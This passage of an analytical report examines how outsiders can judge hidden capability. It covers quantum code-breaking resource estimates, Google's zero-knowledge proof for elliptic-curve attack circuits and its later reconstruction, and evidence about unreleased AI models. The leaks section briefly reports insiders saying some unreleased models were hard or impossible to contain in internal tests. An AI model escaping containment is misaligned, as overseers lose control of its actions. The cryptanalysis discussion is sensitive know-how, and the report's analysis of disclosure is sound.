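| IonQ, with Oxford Ionics (US and UK) | 2025 | — | 0.01%, by the company's account | — |
| USTC, Zuchongzhi 3.2 (China) | December 2025 and 2026 | 107 | About 0.4% | Distance 7, Λ = 1.40; basic gates at distance 3 |
| Hanyuan-1 (China) | October 2025 | 100 | 2% | — |
| Tianyan-504 (China) | December 2024 | 504 | — | — |

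American and British groups lead on nearly every measure. Tianyan-504 has the most qubits of any machine in the table, but Atom Computing's machines, which are not listed, have more than twice as many. European and American work is hard to separate, because Quantinuum has laboratories in both places and IonQ, an American company, bought the British company Oxford Ionics.

Most of these figures come from tests the builders chose. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) describes a more uniform set of timed tests. Quantinuum ran them on Helios and an older machine, using both bare physical qubits and a code that stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones. If more companies ran the same tests, outsiders could compare their machines on both speed and accuracy.

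### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

The estimated number of qubits needed for code-breaking has fallen faster than quantum computers have improved. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimate for RSA-2048 fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to a million in 2025. The table shows the main estimates since 2019.

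| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code on a flat grid, 0.1% error |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Same hardware |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% error, long-range connections |
| Atomic qubits, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms that the machine can move around |
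| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits in which one kind of error is very rare |

Gidney (2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*) combined three recent advances to cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer from 20 million to one million. The first does the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, so the computer holds fewer numbers at once. The second packs idle logical qubits more tightly. The third uses fewer resources to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

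Part of Gidney's reduction in qubits came from allowing a longer calculation. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for five days is 120 million, so the total work fell by only a quarter. Needing fewer qubits still makes an attack more feasible, since building a larger machine is probably harder than waiting a few days.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later, the Pinnacle group did so by changing one of them. The design uses LDPC codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but require checks on qubits that are far apart. With a million qubits, Pinnacle would use only 8 million qubit-hours, so this time the gain was mostly in efficiency.

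It is less certain that anyone can build such a machine. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Google researchers and co-authors, estimates the resources needed to break another kind of encryption but withholds the circuits. It objects that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has simulated Pinnacle's codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode them, which means working out from the checks which errors occurred. It says a flat device with half a million qubits may be easier to build than Pinnacle's smaller one. Google builds flat devices, so it has a stake in this, but Aaronson has the same main worry about wiring in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. He considers the Pinnacle work serious and says he doesn't know how much it shortens the timeline.

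Estimates for other hardware are lower still. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 11,000 to 14,000 neutral atoms could factor an RSA-2048 number, though far more slowly than 102,000 could. Laboratories have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, but computing with atoms is much harder than holding them in place, and the largest error-corrected calculations on neutral atoms have used about 500.

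*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on error rates and the machine's design. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to almost never flip between 0 and 1, leaving mainly one other kind of error to correct. If a qubit flipped about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 22,593. Without the LDPC error-correcting code, it would need almost 50,000. Doubling the rate of the other error adds only about 3,000 qubits.

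Results under the older assumptions are also still improving. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) reduced the calculation to fewer than a billion Toffoli gates. Under Gidney's hardware model, a million-qubit machine would finish it in 2.66 days instead of 3.10.

A country could therefore take the lead in code-breaking without building a larger machine. Outsiders can sometimes track orders for lasers and refrigerators, but Ivezic points out in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* that a faster decoder or a better-compiled circuit changes nothing they could count. Published improvements help everyone, so only unpublished ones create a lead, and even those are of little use without hardware. A group with a secret method that needed only 20,000 qubits would still need a machine with that many good qubits, and the best machines in the first table have between about 100 and 500.

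### DARPA's private view of the companies

The US government probably knows more than anyone else about how Western companies compare. Its defence research agency, DARPA, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than the machine costs. DARPA has assessed more than 20 organisations since mid-2024.

In Stage A, a company has about six months and up to $1 million to describe a plausible machine. In Stage B, it has a year and up to $15 million to produce a research plan and identify what could go wrong. In Stage C, it can receive up to $300 million while a government team tests whether the design would work. According to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024), the aim of Stage C is for the agency and the company to agree that the company is ready to start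 manufacturing. DARPA does not expect this stage to produce the full machine.

Eleven companies had reached Stage B by November 2025. In October 2026 four of them (Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and the Australian company Diraq) joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C. Quantinuum and QuEra were still in Stage B, and Google was in Stage A.

DARPA's stages don't rank the companies, and DARPA says that it judges each one on its own merits and isn't holding a competition. IonQ has reached a later stage than Google, though Google has published much stronger results on error correction. The companies also started at different times. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) notes that Google joined only in September 2025, while Microsoft and PsiQuantum came in through an earlier pilot programme.

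The public learns which companies advance in DARPA's evaluation, but not why. DARPA's evaluators may not disclose a company's confidential information unless both the company and DARPA agree. DARPA also usually restricts publication of its own data, though it shares its conclusions with other parts of the US government. Companies may release their own data, so they can publicise good results and withhold bad ones.

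It is hard even to tell which companies have failed. Quantum Computing Report noted that Rigetti, HP Enterprise and the French company Alice & Bob had been in Stage A but were missing from the first Stage B list, and suggested that some might still be negotiating. None of the three was on DARPA's list of active participants 11 months later, but that list leaves out companies that are between contracts.

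The programme's forecast is more informative. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful machine by 2033. This judgement is significant because DARPA has seen confidential plans, although it also funds the companies. We can't directly infer from it when anyone could break encryption, since a machine might be useful for chemistry first. We also can't use the programme to compare the United States with China, because it includes companies from Australia, Canada, Britain and France but none from China.

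### Papers, patents and public money

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, compares countries by their share of the most-cited tenth of research papers. In 2024, its Critical Technology Tracker put the United States ahead in quantum computing and China ahead in quantum communication and sensing. Such counts show which fields a country has many capable researchers in, but not who has the best machine, because one paper on a working error-corrected processor can matter more than hundreds on theory. They also leave out all research that governments and companies keep secret.

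Papers written with foreign colleagues are another clue to a country's progress, because the co-authors may have seen the laboratory. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that joint quantum papers between EU countries and China increased from 2017 to 2020, but that China's collaboration with the West has since declined. Outsiders now have fewer chances to learn informally how good Chinese equipment is.

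Patents are a weaker guide. They show what applicants want to own, whether or not it works, and a secrecy order or a decision to rely on trade secrets can keep an important invention out of the count. Patents are more useful for showing when interest in a field rose sharply. For example, Chinese firms' patent applications for quantum encryption roughly doubled between 2012 and 2013, to nearly 40.

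Funding figures are less reliable than they look. The Wire China (2025) traces the impression of a Chinese surge partly to a 2022 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which said China had committed $15.3 billion to quantum computing, more than twice as much as EU governments. The committed money may not all have been spent, and nobody outside the Chinese government can easily check how much of it reached laboratories. Beijing announced a fund of about $138 billion in March 2025, but it also covers AI, hydrogen and other fields.

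American announcements have similar problems. The *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) includes a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum. Comparisons of public money also leave out private investment, which matters much more in the United States. Alibaba and Baidu have given up their quantum laboratories, so a larger Chinese public budget may partly replace the kind of private spending that continues in the United States.

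### How far behind is China?

China's published machines cover almost every kind of hardware. The Zuchongzhi series had 62 qubits in 2021 and in 2025 demonstrated error correction that improves with size. Researchers at Tsinghua University have trapped 512 ions in one crystal and read out 300 of them individually. In March 2026 a Shenzhen team performed the first full set of logical operations in silicon, though with only four physical qubits. Jiuzhang 4, the light-based machine, detected 3,050 photons in a task that is extremely hard for ordinary computers, but the task has little practical use and is not a step towards breaking encryption.

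Based on this record, Ivezic estimates that China is about a year behind the United States in error correction, the time between the papers on Willow and Zuchongzhi 3.2. USTC's method may also be easier to scale, because it controls a troublesome kind of error with microwave pulses instead of extra wiring for each qubit. In April 2026 Ivezic still saw logical operations as China's biggest weakness, but that criticism has become less convincing. In June, *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported such operations from Zhejiang University, and USTC's work followed in July. China is still well behind Quantinuum in the number and quality of its logical qubits.

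The published record may not include China's best work. In November 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said it "assumes" that China is aggressively pursuing a code-breaking quantum computer and hiding the location and progress of its most sophisticated programmes. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici 2025), a paper by the Commission's staff, repeats this and adds that most Chinese results lack independent replication.

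The Commission was stating an assumption, which can be sensible for planning without being evidence. It was also urging Congress to put more resources into quantum technology, and a hidden Chinese programme would strengthen that case. The complaint about replication applies to American machines too, since nobody outside Google can build another Willow to check its results. Chinese teams have published their main superconducting results in leading international journals, and remote users have had access to a commercial version of Zuchongzhi 3 since October 2025.

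A more specific claim is that Chinese papers trail actual capability by 18 to 24 months. Ivezic attributes this to "several analysts", whom he doesn't name, and says he can't verify it. He finds a delay plausible because institutions hold the passports of important scientists, and Pan Jianwei, China's best-known quantum physicist, reportedly can no longer travel abroad.

If the claim is right and USTC waited 18 to 24 months to publish its December 2025 result, it had a logical qubit that improved with size by mid-2024 at the latest, before Google announced the same milestone. China would then have let an American company take credit for a famous scientific first. A military programme might accept that, but a university team whose achievements the state celebrates seems unlikely to.

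USTC's latest result supports the same conclusion. The team posted *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) in July, a month after the Zhejiang paper and about five months before the journal version. The team may still have waited before July, but Western laboratories wait too. Ivezic puts the ordinary delay between a result and a paper at 6 to 18 months, even when researchers publish openly. Only the difference between Chinese and American delays affects the comparison.

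Chinese institutions also have strong reasons to announce successes. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported USTC's December result on the day the journal published it (周 and 汪, 2026, *我国学者在量子纠错领域取得关键突破*). Federici acknowledges that Beijing usually publicises its apparent achievements. The publicity is sometimes exaggerated. State media called a Peking University device a breakthrough in quantum computing chips, although Ivezic says it isn't a computing chip in any practical sense. Origin Quantum, a Chinese company, planned to have 1,024 qubits by 2025 but reached 72.

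These incentives make it less likely that USTC is holding back its main results for years, but they are weak evidence about any separate classified programme that never intended to publish. Such a programme would probably need many of the same specialists and much of the same equipment, so it might not be far ahead of the public one, though this is a guess. On the published evidence, China is about a year behind in storing quantum information and probably further behind in computing with it.

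### Communication and sensing

China leads in quantum communication, at least in the amount of infrastructure it has built. The main technology, quantum key distribution, sends encryption keys as particles of light. Eavesdropping disturbs the particles, which reveals the intrusion. China launched the first satellite for this purpose in 2016. By August 2025 its ground network stretched over 10,000 kilometres and reached 80 cities.

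The network's size makes the advantage look larger than it is. The signal can't travel the whole way, so relay stations decrypt and re-encrypt the keys, and anyone who controls a station can read them. The United States is behind partly because it has chosen a different defence. The NSA advises against using quantum key distribution for national security systems and prefers post-quantum cryptography.

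In quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very precise measurements, neither China nor the United States is clearly ahead. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) found each leading in some areas. Better sensors could help submarines navigate without satellites or help an enemy find them. These sensors may affect a war sooner than quantum computers will, since some already work outside the laboratory. Neither country has much reason to publish how well its military versions work at sea.

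## Can a laboratory prove a result without revealing it?

Aaronson warned that researchers would stop publishing estimates of the computing resources needed to break real encryption, just as Frisch and Peierls had withheld their uranium estimate. Three months later, Google's quantum researchers tried a compromise. They published an estimate of the resources needed for a new attack and a mathematical proof that they had its key part, but withheld the design, which stayed secret for about two months.

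### Google's estimate

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography that protects web traffic, encrypted messages and most cryptocurrencies. It uses the points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A private key is a large secret number, k, and the public key is the point you reach by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Computing the public key from the private one is quick, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer do this. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so breaking them would take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA.

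*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, which Google released in March 2026, gives two versions of the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The researchers estimated that either could run on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

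The calculation would take around 20 minutes. But half of it is the same for every key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker could sometimes intercept one before it went through.

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained why Google withheld the circuits, the detailed lists of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. Criminals or hostile states could use them as instructions. But if Google said nothing, people relying on older estimates would think they had more time to switch to post-quantum cryptography than they did. Publishing figures without evidence could also do harm, because a false alarm could damage the public confidence on which a cryptocurrency's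 value depends.

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer, wait a few months for a repair and then publish. Google's researchers argued that a longer delay was reasonable here because elliptic-curve cryptography is so hard to replace. The company also "engaged with the U.S. government", though Babbush and Neven don't say which agencies it spoke to or what they asked for. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

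Craig Gidney, who designed the circuits, later gave a less formal account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He wrote that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and had expected to publish it, as he had with similar work. This time he met resistance, and the compromise was a zero-knowledge proof. The concern was that code-breaking quantum computers might arrive within a few years, before some companies, especially hardware makers, had replaced their encryption. Gidney thought this timing unlikely but gave it a probability of more than 10%.

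### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. Someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a circuit for adding two points on the curve. Shor's algorithm has to do this 28 times, and these additions make up nearly all the computation in the attack. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but this one only does arithmetic. If it starts with one definite pair of points, instead of a quantum combination of many pairs, an ordinary computer can simulate it step by step and check the answer.

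The procedure had four steps:

1. Google wrote a checking program and published it, so that anyone could see what it tested.
2. Google ran the program on the secret circuit. The program first computed a hash, a short digital fingerprint that identifies the circuit without revealing it.
3. The program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, and confirmed that the circuit gave the right answer for each. Google couldn't choose easy inputs, because any change to the circuit would change the tests.
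4. The program counted the circuit's qubits and Toffoli gates and confirmed that they were within limits that Google made public. These were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other.

Google ran the checking program inside software that records every step of a computation and condenses the record into a short proof. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit or repeating the tests.

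The figures for the full attack follow from these limits. Each addition also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates, or about 197,000, to look up points in a table, as well as 16 more qubits. The second circuit therefore needs at most 1,441 qubits and

28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million

gates, which is within the announced 1,450 and 70 million.

Passing 9,024 tests doesn't show that a circuit is always right. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass them all with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁹. One that failed on only 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, and a cheat could keep making trivial changes to it, each producing a new set of tests, until it passed. Such rare errors matter little for the attack, because Shor's algorithm still usually works if a small share of the additions go wrong.

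The proof covers less than Google's headline claims. No program checked the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about error rates and hardware that readers had to judge. The proof also gives only upper limits on the resources the circuits need, so Google could have had more efficient circuits than it announced.

Google's researchers acknowledged that the form of the proof revealed a little about their method, for example that it processes numbers in blocks, as every recent design does. They also pointed out that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

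### A false proof and a reconstruction

Some cryptographers were sceptical from the start. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a thread on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list, Simon doubted attack claims that come without details, while acknowledging the good reputations of some of the paper's authors. Another contributor, Jeffrey Burdges, saw no reason for secrecy, since a capable state could hire people to reproduce the result. He suggested that the proof was a clever way to attract attention and gain time to finish further papers.

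In mid-April, Trail of Bits published a false proof that passed Google's check. The proof was for a purported circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. The firm had found faults in the checking program that made it possible to hide the resources a specially prepared input really required, but it had not found a better attack. Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits, and Trail of Bits agrees that the faults did not affect Google's scientific claims.

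Anyone would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but a forger could have claimed a believable number. So for the first two weeks, people who accepted Google's result were relying on the reputations of its researchers. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in the people who write the software rather than in scientific experts. The firm found the faults only because Google had published the checking program and documented it well.

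The secret became public at the start of June, when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. André Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, also published his code so that anyone could reproduce the result.

Adding two points involves multiplying and dividing very large numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and these operations take the most computation. Division uses a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly reduces a pair of numbers by subtracting and halving. A quantum circuit can't simply discard its intermediate results, so storing them takes many qubits. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm on one pair of numbers and keeps a compressed record of the steps. It then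 repeats those steps on a second pair to get the answer. This saves qubits because the circuit never holds both pairs in full at the same time.

Schrottenloher took this idea from a paper that Google researchers had published in October 2025 about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney congratulated him and confirmed that the key ideas were the same. Gidney's team had known that anyone could work out the secret by reading its earlier papers. Quantum circuits for different tasks share basic parts, such as adders and multipliers, so to protect this circuit properly, Google would also have had to withhold its earlier work on multiplication.

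### What an announcement gives away

Gidney gave three reasons why this kind of disclosure would fail even without such clues. One is that saying you have a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.

A public contest inspired by Google's paper invited people to design circuits for adding points. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion by 26 July. Google's score was about 3 billion. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the contest's organisers, also co-authored Google's paper.

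The contest was easier than the real problem because it assumed one of the two points was known in advance. Many entries also included trivial changes that gave them a more favourable set of tests. But Long and colleagues adapted the best circuit for use in an actual attack, and the adapted circuit still needed only 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. It gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes another open design from September, with about 45% less counted work than the limit Google published for its low-gate circuit.

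It isn't clear how much the AI agents sped this up, since nobody ran a comparison without them. They did much of the testing of small changes and occasionally helped find larger ones. If using agents this way becomes normal, such secrets will probably not last as long, because an AI agent can try thousands of variations on any problem that a program can score.

Gidney's second reason is that just knowing a solution exists can help someone find it. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A commenter on Aaronson's post gave an example from cryptography. In 2017 researchers announced an attack on a conventional encryption method but withheld the details, and someone else worked out the attack within a week.

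Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence for this, because he had Google's earlier paper to work from. He had already published with colleagues on the same problem, so he might have found the improvement anyway. Even so, he knew from Google's figures how good a circuit to look for. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, calls it a contradiction to publish a circuit's resource requirements while trying to conceal the circuit.

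The third reason is that if you prove that only you know how to do something, everyone learns whom to threaten. This matters little while nobody has a machine that could run the circuits, but Gidney thinks it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof once code-breaking quantum computers exist.

Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly," and in this case that seems right. Secrecy delayed the spread of the circuits by two months, at a time when nobody could have run them, and made it harder for defenders to check the estimate.

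Google hid its method but published the equivalent of the number that Frisch and Peierls hid. Defenders need that number to plan, but it could also persuade a government to pay for a code-breaking machine. Better secrecy about the circuits would not have removed that risk.

Another company was able to use Google's figures immediately without knowing how Google's circuits worked. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, which appeared at almost the same time as Google's paper, combined Google's numbers of logical qubits and gates with a new form of error correction. The researchers, many from a new company called Oratomic, estimated that about 26,000 neutral atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in ten days.

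### Publishing everything, or nothing

Oratomic published its design. According to *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, the company argued in a disclosure statement that withholding such results would slow the field, and that credible figures would let researchers, companies and governments plan without relying on speculation. It also had a commercial reason to publish. The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026) shows that the company announced its launch on the same day and used the research to promote it.

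Oratomic's paper describes the error-correcting codes for its smaller, slower designs in detail, but the ten-day estimate relies on codes that the researchers had not yet published. They called that estimate preliminary.

Aaronson was drawn to secrecy at first. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he recalls thinking again of Frisch and Peierls when he heard about the two papers in advance. The cryptographers and security experts he most respects strongly disagreed with the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. If that frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. Aaronson also doubted that withholding the circuits would help much, since other groups might soon find them once they knew the circuits existed.

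The comparison with 1940 is weak in one respect, because a warning is more useful to defenders now than it would have been then. People can replace vulnerable encryption before a quantum computer can break it, whereas cities had no comparable defense against an atomic bomb. A warning is less useful for systems that are hard to change, and useless for messages that an adversary has already recorded.

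In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Ivezic agrees with Gidney that open publication is best, but expects company lawyers and security officials to conclude from Google's experience that partial disclosure failed and that total silence would have worked. A laboratory that publishes nothing gives rivals no figures to aim for, and nobody knows whom to pressure. He has heard rumours, which he stresses he can't verify, that at least a couple of companies are already holding back results.

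This is plausible, particularly for laboratories that depend on government money. Gidney's argument about threats also favours silence over openness once the machines exist. But a company that stayed silent would lose the kind of publicity that Oratomic got from its paper, and another group could find the same result and take the credit. The company would also give up Google's original aim of persuading people to replace their encryption in time.

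### Sealed claims and public challenges

Scientists had ways to claim a discovery without revealing it long before zero-knowledge proofs. In the 1670s, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram of a Latin phrase and revealed the solution two years later. A modern laboratory can do the same by publishing the hash of a document. The hash reveals almost nothing about the document, and the laboratory can later use it to prove that it had the document by a certain date. Until the laboratory releases the document, though, the hash doesn't prove the result, because the document might be nonsense.

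A public challenge is more convincing. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a contest by solving thirty problems about cubic equations set by a rival. His success showed that he had a general method without revealing what it was. It also drew the attention of Gerolamo Cardano, who pressed him for the method, obtained it by promising to keep it secret, and published it in 1545.

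The equivalent today would be to factor a large public number or to sign a message with someone else's private key, with their permission. Ivezic recommends demanding such a demonstration from anyone who claims to have broken encryption but says that secrecy rules prevent them from explaining how. The test would work even if nobody trusted the claimant. Factoring a 2048-bit number would prove that someone could break RSA at that size, but would not reveal whether they had used a quantum computer or a new method on an ordinary one.

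Only someone who can already break the encryption can give a demonstration of this kind, so it comes too late to serve as a warning. It also gives away the most important secret, which is that they can break it. An intelligence agency that could read its rivals' messages would have every reason not to take part, because the rivals would immediately change their encryption. So a company that boasts of this ability but gives no demonstration probably doesn't have it, but we can infer little when a government gives none.

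Small challenges are easier to organise but can be meaningless. The QDay Prize offered one bitcoin, worth around $77,000, to whoever used a quantum computer to break the largest elliptic-curve key. The winner broke a 15-bit key. When a programmer, Yuval Adam, then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers, the winning program worked just as well.

Gidney had warned the organisers about this when they invited him to enter (*The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, 2026). There are only 32,768 possible 15-bit numbers, and an ordinary computer can easily check each one, so random guessing will soon find the right key, but it is no help with a 256-bit key. Gidney recommends that experimenters check that their method stops working when it should, for example when they unplug the quantum computer. The organisers later accepted his criticism.

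### Mathematical proofs and trusted testers

An AI company can show what an unreleased model can do by publishing something the model made. Mathematics is well suited to this because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, OpenAI published its unreleased model's solutions to the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, so anyone with enough mathematical training could check them. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean is even easier to verify, because a small program can check every step.

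A correct proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. The company may have made thousands of attempts, used a huge amount of computing power or had help from mathematicians. A test with new problems and a time limit gives stronger evidence of the model's ability, but OpenAI ran its Olympiad test itself, so outsiders had to trust its account of the conditions. A company may also have had the ability for months before it published the result.

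Publishing a proof reveals much less about the model than Google's figures revealed about its circuits. A rival can study the mathematics but can't work out from it how the company trained the model. The rival also learns that a model can solve such problems, which may persuade it to spend more on similar research. If the mathematics is dangerous, such as a new way to break encryption, the company can't publish the proof safely. In principle it could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that its secret argument passes the checker, though it would face the same difficulties as Google.

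Zero-knowledge proofs are also hard to use for claims about a model's general ability. Google could reduce its claim to arithmetic with right and wrong answers, but no program can reliably test whether a model is a good researcher. Even when answers are easy to score, proving that a particular secret model produced them would require recording every step of a huge calculation, which would probably take far too much computing power for a frontier model.

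The remaining option is to let a trusted tester run the system and report the result. CAISI and its British counterpart test AI models this way, and DARPA reviews quantum companies' plans in a similar way. A tester can examine things that no checking program covers, such as whether assumptions about hardware are realistic. It can also choose its own questions, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

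Outsiders then have to trust the tester as well as the company. With the AI encryption findings, for example, the public has to rely mostly on official confirmation, and nobody outside can repeat the check. The tester's staff could also leak what they see or come under pressure to reveal it. If the tester is an intelligence agency such as the NSA, it may have its own uses for the secret, such as breaking encryption with a method that a company showed it as proof.

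## What can outsiders infer about what is kept hidden?

Testers who see inside a company can publish only what it allows, so everyone else has to rely on leaks, published results and physical traces. Judging by this evidence, the best unreleased American AI models are very likely well ahead of the released ones, but it is unclear by how much. Outsiders have far less evidence about Chinese models and any secret quantum computers.

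Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a model is hard to observe before its release. Once a company sells access, users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine the model. While only employees use it, none of this happens. Kwon and Casper's claim that information then comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it is slightly too strong, since employees also talk to journalists.

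### Leaks and mathematical proofs

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. So many sources at two rival companies are hard to dismiss, and neither company denied the claim in the replies Mills quotes.

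However, the sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test scores and no estimate in months. "Far more powerful" could describe half a year of progress or much less. Some insiders think companies should stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful current ones are.

A mathematical proof is better evidence because anyone can check it. On 20 November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. So by that date at the latest, Anthropic had a model that could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics with an expert's help.

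Outsiders will find it harder to judge how much of the work was Claude's. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), Alpoge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, which suggests that Claude contributed a great deal. The proof also doesn't show that released models would have failed, since perhaps nobody had tried them with as much computing power.

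Anthropic had already published a related result on 10 August. The Riemann hypothesis is that an infinite set of numbers, the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%, and that the company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

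The full proof came 102 days later. Outsiders don't know whether the same model produced both results, so the interval doesn't show how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company also chose when to publish, and the proof appeared the day after its stock-market debut. Alpoge acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically.

OpenAI's mathematical results are broader. Mills reports that one of its unreleased models helped produce hundreds of proofs, and in September the company announced a solution to another famous problem, about the equations for fluid motion. Hundreds of results are better evidence of general mathematical ability than one success, which might be due largely to luck or unusual effort.

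Unreleased models are probably furthest ahead of released ones in mathematics. Companies improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. An unreleased model could therefore be far ahead in mathematics but only slightly better at judging which research projects are worth starting.

Employees sometimes describe the advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had made his team so much more productive that some products planned for mid-2027 would come out about six months early. Sottiaux was promoting a model his company had just begun to sell, but outsiders can check the schedule he gave.

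### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen more than most outsiders. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models in the first half of the year. From August to October it then investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR worked from the unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of their training and interviews with staff. METR didn't use the models itself for this study.

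METR tracked how Anthropic's models scored over time on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It could date models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The stated range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty could put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

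Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

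Released models can give a false impression of how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

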